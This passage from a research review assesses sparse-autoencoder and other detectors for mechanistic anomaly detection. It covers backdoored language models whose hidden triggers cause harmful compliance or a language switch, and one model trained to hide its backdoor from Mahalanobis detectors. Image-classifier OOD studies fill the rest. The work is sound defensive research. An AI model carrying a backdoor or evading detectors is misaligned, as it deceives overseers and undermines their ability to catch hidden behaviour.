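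Using SAEs from the base model might have worsened the detectors' performance, but it can't fully explain the failures, because detectors on the fine-tuned model's raw activations failed on the same datasets. An SAE trained on the fine-tuned model might isolate a weak signal that the Mahalanobis distance loses among thousands of dimensions, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

The quirks are also artificial. A name triggers them, and the wrong answers follow a fixed rule. Johnston and colleagues expect real tasks to differ systematically from theirs, and say performance could drop to chance.

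EleutherAI found the Llama results discouraging for its MAD methods in general, because a model could be clearly quirky without any of them reliably detecting it. The group then gave MAD lower priority, but said it might return to the problem with a significantly new approach.

### SAE features in backdoored models

In 2026, other researchers applied SAEs to backdoored language models, which behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. Backdoors seem well suited to testing MAD, but these studies mostly rely on information that someone building a MAD system would not have.

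Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, take a clean model and a backdoored version of it, and run both on prompts that they know contain the trigger. They encode the activations of both models with the same SAE and compute the average change in each latent:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\big].$$

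Because the two models receive the same prompts, the differences between them should come from the backdoor and not from the text. The detector is a classifier trained on the ten latents that change most under one backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests. Its training prompts are labelled as clean or triggered, and it is then applied unchanged to models with other backdoors.

In MAD, this would be like having a set of questions labelled as Bob's and a copy of the model from before it learned to imitate him. With that information, the problem becomes ordinary supervised classification, which someone building a MAD detector can't do.

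The transfer step is closer to MAD because the classifier gets no examples of the new backdoor. It works only if the new backdoor uses some of the same latents as the old one. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.601 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.807 on Gemma 3 12B. On five of six models, it beat the mean-difference direction, which runs from the average clean activation to the average triggered one in the raw activations. On the sixth, Qwen3 32B, it scored slightly lower, 0.662 against 0.672. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the advantage to the SAE, but a classifier that combines ten numbers is also more flexible than a single direction, which may explain some of the advantage.

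Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, also rank latents using known triggers, but one of their experiments bears on what an SAE's training data needs to include. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models in which a fixed Latin phrase makes the model continue an English prompt in French or German. They trained SAEs on the 8-billion-parameter model with different amounts of triggered text, then looked for the single latent that best separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones.

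At layer 15, the best latent for the French trigger reached an F1 score of 1.00 when about 1% of the SAE's training data contained triggers, 0.95 at about 0.02%, and 0.82 with none. At layer 26, the scores were 0.87, 0.30 and 0.17. So an SAE can learn a latent that responds to a trigger absent from its training data, at least at some layers, which is mildly encouraging for MAD. However, these SAEs were trained on a model that already had the backdoor, while EleutherAI's were trained on a model without the quirk.

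Antoun and colleagues could search for the best latent because they knew the trigger, which a MAD builder would not. The unseen-latent count might not require that search, because a latent that fires on the trigger and never on trusted data would add to the count without anyone identifying it. Antoun and colleagues' experiments did not test whether one such latent would stand out among the harmless new ones.

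Their other main result is that some latents that detected the trigger perfectly had no influence on the model's behaviour. One latent in an attention layer had an F1 score of 1.0, yet removing the selected latents at that site did not reduce the switching to French, and activating them almost never caused it. A detector that relied on this latent would be recognising an odd phrase in the prompt, which is closer to OOD detection than to MAD.

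### Detection without activations

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (ICML 2026), Keenan, Leckie and Erfani study MAD itself, with trusted data and no labelled anomalies. They don't use activations. They reason that if two inputs depend on the same mechanism, small changes to the network's weights should affect both similarly.

The method starts from the trained weights and takes many small, partly random steps around them. At each step, it records a loss for every trusted example and for the new input, based on how well the altered network still predicts the original network's output. It then correlates the new input's losses with those of each trusted example and averages the correlations. A low average means the trusted data do not account for the output, so the input is suspicious.

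For example, suppose a trusted input has losses of 1.0, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.3 under four versions of the weights. A normal input's losses of 2.0, 2.8, 1.8 and 2.6 rise and fall in step with these, giving a correlation of 1. A backdoored input with losses of 0.75, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.25 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted input.

Keenan and colleagues argue that backdoors should stand out in this way because a hidden mechanism has to leave normal performance intact, so it will tend to depend on directions in weight space that hardly matter for normal inputs. They confirmed this in a small image network but have not checked it in large models.

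On backdoored language models, the method's AUROC was between 0.982 and 1.000. The baselines, none of which uses an SAE, were the Mahalanobis distance; Mahalanobis++, which normalises the activations before computing that distance; TED, which follows an input's nearest neighbours through the layers; and a variational autoencoder, which compresses activations into a short, dense code.

These baselines did reasonably well on a simple trigger once the model had learned it thoroughly, with AUROCs from 0.943 to 0.972 on Gemma 2 2B. They did much worse when the trigger was a biography showing that the user is a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.554 and the best baseline, TED, reached 0.761, while Keenan and colleagues' method scored 0.982. In another test, they trained the model to hide its backdoor from Mahalanobis detectors. The Mahalanobis distance then scored 0.660 and their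 own method 1.000. SAE latents are computed from the same activations, so an SAE detector may well be vulnerable to such training too, but that would need a separate test.

The method is slow, taking about 26 seconds per input on Llama 3.1 8B and about 12 seconds on Gemma 2 2B, where the activation-based baselines took about a tenth of a second. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using their method to check the inputs it flags. An SAE detector could serve as the faster detector, but judging by EleutherAI's results, the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations would do just as well without training an SAE.

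They also applied functional attribution to EleutherAI's quirky arithmetic models, where it separated the characters' mechanisms. Simple activation-based detectors already worked on arithmetic, so this result leaves open whether functional attribution would succeed on population or sentiment. A limited search of papers since June 2025 found no other SAE detector tested on a MAD task.

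## Tests on image classifiers, and detection scores as a measure of autoencoder quality

In the quirky-model test, an SAE did not help a detector. Jenner and colleagues also hoped that detection scores could measure how good an SAE is, which would be useful because interpretability is hard to score directly.

The most common way to score a latent's interpretability uses a language model as the judge. The judge is given text that activates the latent and writes an explanation of what the latent responds to. In a separate prompt, it is given new text with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the highlighting matches the explanation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to SAEs trained on the Pythia language models and on copies of those models with random weights. The scores for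 the trained and random versions overlapped on the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. The gap was clearer in small models.

The activations of a network with random weights still depend on its input tokens, even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that latents in the random networks tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens. Such latents are easy to explain, so they can score well without representing anything learned in training. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the standard scores do not reflect this difference.

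A detection score can be computed without explanations or a judge. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* argues that any interpretability method good enough to be useful should solve the current kind of MAD task quite easily. If so, a poor detection score is evidence that an SAE isn't useful, but a good score doesn't show that anyone can understand its latents. Jenner and colleagues say that MAD benchmarks won't measure understanding and that MAD may not need sparsity. They also see a significant risk that researchers will optimise for imperfect benchmarks.

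Detectors could fail the random-network check too. In the original quirky tasks, even a random network's activations would differ between the names Alice and Bob. EleutherAI's version with 32 names is safer, because there is no reason to expect a random network to represent twelve Bob-like names similarly.

For detection scores to measure SAE quality, a detector on the SAE's latents should beat the same detector on the raw activations. It should also beat detectors that use other sets of directions, such as principal components. Otherwise, the SAE is only one of many adequate choices. When several SAEs are trained on the same model, the better ones should score higher.

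Three 2026 studies of image classifiers provide some of this evidence. They test OOD detection, so a detector scores well by flagging unfamiliar images, whether or not the classifier processes them unusually. The classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Near-OOD images resemble those classes without belonging to them, while far-OOD images are less similar. These studies multiply AUROC by 100, so random guessing scores 50.

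### The same score without the autoencoder

Karmacharya and colleagues call their detector SAID. They train one SAE at each of four layers and store the average latent vector $\mu_{c,l}$ for every class *c* at every layer *l*. For a new image, they take the class the classifier predicts and compute

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{c,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert \mu_{c,l}\rVert},$$

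which is the cosine similarity between the image's latents and the class average, averaged over the layers *L*. A low score means the image is suspicious.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two patterns of active latents match, regardless of their overall strength. If the class average is (2, 1, 0, 0), an image with latents (4, 2, 0, 0) scores 1, the maximum, even though its latents are twice as strong. An image with (2.5, 0, 0, 1.2) scores about 0.81, because one expected latent is inactive and an unexpected one is active.

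On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, SAID's AUROC averaged 92.4 over eight datasets of unfamiliar content, compared with 89.4 for the best baseline, a Mahalanobis detector. On ResNet-50, an older convolutional design, the averages were 89.6 and 89.3.

Most of SAID's lead on ViT comes from images that look very different from ordinary photographs of objects. It scored 98.6 on handwritten digits, against 94.7 for the best baseline, and 95.3 on close-ups of textures, against 92.5. On the two near-OOD datasets, it was level with RMDS, a variant of the Mahalanobis detector. On ResNet-50, it did much worse than the best baseline on SSB-hard, the harder of the two, scoring 64.3 against 72.5.

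Some of SAID's advantage probably comes from using several layers. Karmacharya and colleagues found that textures were easiest to detect in earlier layers, which a detector limited to the final layer can't use. Adding intermediate layers also raised the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector by more than it raised SAID's. They say that SAID still has the higher absolute score. But the nearest-neighbour scores they cite are within one point of the final-layer scores that Shin and Kim (2026) report in *Don't Replace, Complement*, on all five datasets that both papers use. So they seem to have compared SAID on four layers with a nearest-neighbour detector that used only the final layer.

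Karmacharya and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to compute the same cosine score on the raw activations of the same four layers. We therefore can't tell from their results how much the SAEs contribute. On the quirky models, matching the layers removed nearly all of the SAE's apparent gain.

A detector that uses only one layer avoids this problem. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, train an SAE on the single vector that ViT uses to summarise an image. For each class, they select the 15% of latents with the highest average activation. They then convert both the new image's activations and the class averages on those latents into shares that add up to 1, and measure how far the image's shares *P* are from the class's shares *Q*:

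$$D(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

If the class shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the image's shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the score is about 0.17. The score is 0 when the shares are identical.

This detector averaged an AUROC of 87.26 on ViT, slightly below RMDS at 87.60. It had the lowest false positive rate in the main comparison, accepting 40.96% of OOD images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal images. However, that comparison leaves out Mahalanobis++ (MDS++), which uses raw activations. Oh and colleagues report its results in an appendix, where it has a higher AUROC than their detector on four of the five datasets. Its false positive rates there average 39.5%, so it was also slightly better on the measure they emphasise.

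This doesn't isolate the SAE's effect either, since the two detectors use different scores. The score Oh and colleagues designed needs non-negative inputs, so it doesn't apply directly to raw activations, many of which are negative.

Their analysis also shows how much OOD detection can differ from MAD. Wildlife images that the classifier labels as "plant pot" activate the same main latents as real plant pots, but more weakly. The classifier is arguably applying its usual mechanism to weaker evidence, so perhaps a MAD detector should not flag these images, although an OOD detector should.

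### Other ways of choosing directions

Shin and Kim provide the best controls. Their method, PLUS, uses an SAE to choose directions in activation space but does not score the latents themselves, because two images of the same class have few active latents in common. On ViT, only about 9% of the latents active on either image were active on both, which is about five of the 32 active on each image. The average pattern for a class may be stable, but a single image shows only a small part of it.

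PLUS therefore fixes a set of directions for each class in advance:

1. For each class, find the 16 latents with the highest average activation on training images.
2. Take the decoder directions of those latents and convert them into 16 directions at right angles that span the same subspace. Call the resulting matrix $Q_c$.
3. Project the class's training activations onto these directions, and compute their mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$.
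4. For a new image, project its raw activations onto the directions for its predicted class, and compute the squared Mahalanobis distance there:

$$D_c^2(x) = \big(Q_c^\top(x-b)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1}\big(Q_c^\top(x-b)-\mu_c\big).$$

The covariance matrix is only 16 by 16, so 300 or fewer images per class are enough to estimate it. The method then standardises this distance and adds half the result to an existing detector's standardised score.

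Shin and Kim tested PLUS with 18 detectors on seven classifiers, and near-OOD AUROC rose in all 126 combinations. Far-OOD results improved in most cases, but adding PLUS to MDS++ on ViT lowered far-OOD AUROC from 93.29 to 92.26 while raising near-OOD AUROC from 79.87 to 81.09.

The improvement in all 18 detectors is less surprising given that many were weak to begin with. On ViT, adding PLUS raised GradNorm's score from 39.28 to 59.37, which is still poor, and almost any decent detector would have helped. But Shin and Kim also added PLUS to 714 combinations of two existing detectors, and near-OOD AUROC rose every time, so PLUS does seem to capture something the other detectors miss.

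To test whether this depends on the SAE, Shin and Kim replaced the 16 directions in PLUS with alternatives and kept everything else the same. The table gives the near-OOD AUROC of MDS++ with each version added. The last column gives the most that each version falls behind the best one on any of the seven classifiers.

| Source of the 16 directions | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Mean of seven | Largest shortfall |
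|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MDS++ alone) | 79.87 | 74.71 | 77.81 | – |
| Most active latents for the class | 81.23 | 78.22 | 79.73 | 0.93 |
| Principal components of the class | 81.64 | 76.69 | 79.70 | 1.91 |
| Principal components of all classes | 80.05 | 77.01 | 79.20 | 2.01 |
| Largest raw coordinates for the class | 79.82 | 76.75 | 78.49 | 2.66 |
| Random latents | 79.34 | 74.83 | 77.66 | 3.42 |
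| Random directions | 79.57 | 74.47 | 77.70 | 3.75 |

Random directions and random latents are no better than MDS++ alone, so choosing the right directions matters. But principal components, which need no SAE, do as well on average as the most active latents. They do better than the latents on five of the seven classifiers, and the SAE is the best choice only on ResNet-50. The SAE's average gain is 1.92 points over MDS++ alone, but 0.03 points over a detector with principal components for each class.

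Shin and Kim prefer SAE directions because their performance never falls far behind, whereas principal components do noticeably worse on ResNet-50 and ResNet-18. They don't claim that SAE directions perform best. They suggest that principal components do worse on ResNet-50 because each class's directions come from that class's images alone, while an SAE learns from every class. Reliability across models is a reasonable argument for using an SAE, but it has little to do with whether the latents are interpretable.

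The individual latents hardly matter to this score, because the distance depends only on the subspace that the 16 directions span. Suppose one SAE has separate latents for fur and wheels, and a second SAE has two latents that each mix fur and wheels. If both pairs span the same plane, they produce the same distances and the same AUROC, even though an interpretability researcher would much prefer the first SAE.

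### Ranking autoencoders by their detection scores

If better SAEs gave better detection, researchers could use AUROC to choose between SAEs. The image studies varied the size and sparsity of their SAEs, and their results are not encouraging for this use.

When Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID on ViT, AUROC rose as they let more latents be active at once, and levelled off only at about 448. Their SAEs for this classifier had 2,048 latents, so the best settings kept about a fifth of them active. ViT's activation vector has only 768 dimensions, so an SAE with 448 active latents is hardly a sparse description of it, and comes closer to the trivial reconstruction that Gao and colleagues warned about. Choosing SAEs by their SAID scores would therefore lead to denser ones, which are usually harder to interpret, so the 2024 post's caveat about sparsity matters in practice.

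Oh and colleagues found no such trend. They tried SAEs with 3,840 to 11,520 latents and 32 to 256 active at a time, and AUROC stayed fairly flat. Their detector is therefore easy to use, since its settings need little tuning, but it is a poor test of SAEs because quite different ones get similar scores.

The number of latents does not give a consistent ranking either. In Shin and Kim's experiments, increasing the number of latents from two to twelve times the number of activation dimensions changed the near-OOD AUROC of PLUS by at most half a point on four of the seven classifiers. ResNet-18 did best with 24,576 latents and MaxViT-T with 1,536, though both classifiers have 512-dimensional activations. On six of the seven classifiers, the best size for near-OOD detection was not the best size for far-OOD detection. A ranking of SAEs by AUROC would therefore depend on which anomalies the experimenter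 chose.

Changing the score affected AUROC much more than changing the SAE did. With the SAE fixed, Oh and colleagues' score reached an AUROC of 87.26, Euclidean distance 85.25 and cosine similarity 81.36. But cosine similarity was the best score Karmacharya and colleagues tried on the same type of classifier. Their SAEs covered several layers and they used all the latents, which may explain the disagreement. A low AUROC may just mean that the score doesn't suit the SAE.

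These results don't rule out detection as a measure of SAE quality, because none of the three studies set out to compare SAEs of known quality. An experimenter could do this with artificial data, where the true features are known, by counting how many each SAE recovers. If SAEs that recover more features also have higher AUROC with the same detector and layer, then AUROC would be a reasonable substitute for that count on real models, where the true features are unknown. Without such evidence, a high AUROC mostly shows that an SAE works with a particular detector on a particular task.

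An SAE can also have good properties that detection scores don't measure. Shin and Kim found that related classes share latents. On ViT, the 16 most active latents of two dog breeds overlapped about nine times as much as those of random classes. This could help someone see what the classifier treats as common to dogs. Principal components computed separately for each class don't correspond across classes in this way, but the two methods have the same average AUROC.

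### Other tests of autoencoders

Other tests measure interpretability more directly. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out that the usual scores mix up the quality of a latent with the quality of its written explanation, which depends on details such as the prompt. They instead show a judge five short texts, four of which activate the latent, and ask which one doesn't. People answered correctly 64% of the time on 105 latents, where guessing would give 20%. A language model's scores for those latents correlated with the human scores at 0.83.

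The puzzle gives every latent its own score, while AUROC gives one number for an SAE and a detector together. It also tests whether people can see what a latent responds to, which is close to what interpretability researchers want. But the puzzle would be easy for a latent that fires on a single word, so it might have the same problem with random networks that Heap and colleagues found in the usual scores.

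Sparse probing is closer to anomaly detection. The experimenter trains a classifier on a few latents to predict a labelled property, and compares it with a classifier trained on the raw activations. Because a probe is trained with labels, it can find a useful latent whose effect on an anomaly score would be obscured by thousands of others. For example, every SAE detector failed on the population questions, but a probe could show whether any latent distinguishes Alice from Bob.

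Results with probes are mixed. In the image study described earlier, a linear classifier on the original representation clearly beat the best combination of latents. Mahmoud and colleagues' backdoor classifier, which is in effect a sparse probe, usually beat a single direction in the raw activations. These results don't conflict, because a single direction is a weaker baseline than a full classifier on the raw activations.

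Both probing and anomaly detection can give high scores to latents that the model doesn't use, like some of the trigger latents that Antoun and colleagues found. Steering tests address this by changing a latent and checking whether the output changes as expected. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, SAEs did worse than simple baselines, although *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* disputes this.

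Paulo and Belrose see only weak consensus about which benchmarks to use. SAEBench, released by Karvonen and colleagues in 2025, combines tests of possible applications with tests for known faults such as feature absorption. In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept fails to fire because a more specific latent has taken over some of its cases. An anomaly detection task would fit well in such a collection, because a high AUROC alone could not make up for latents that nobody can interpret.
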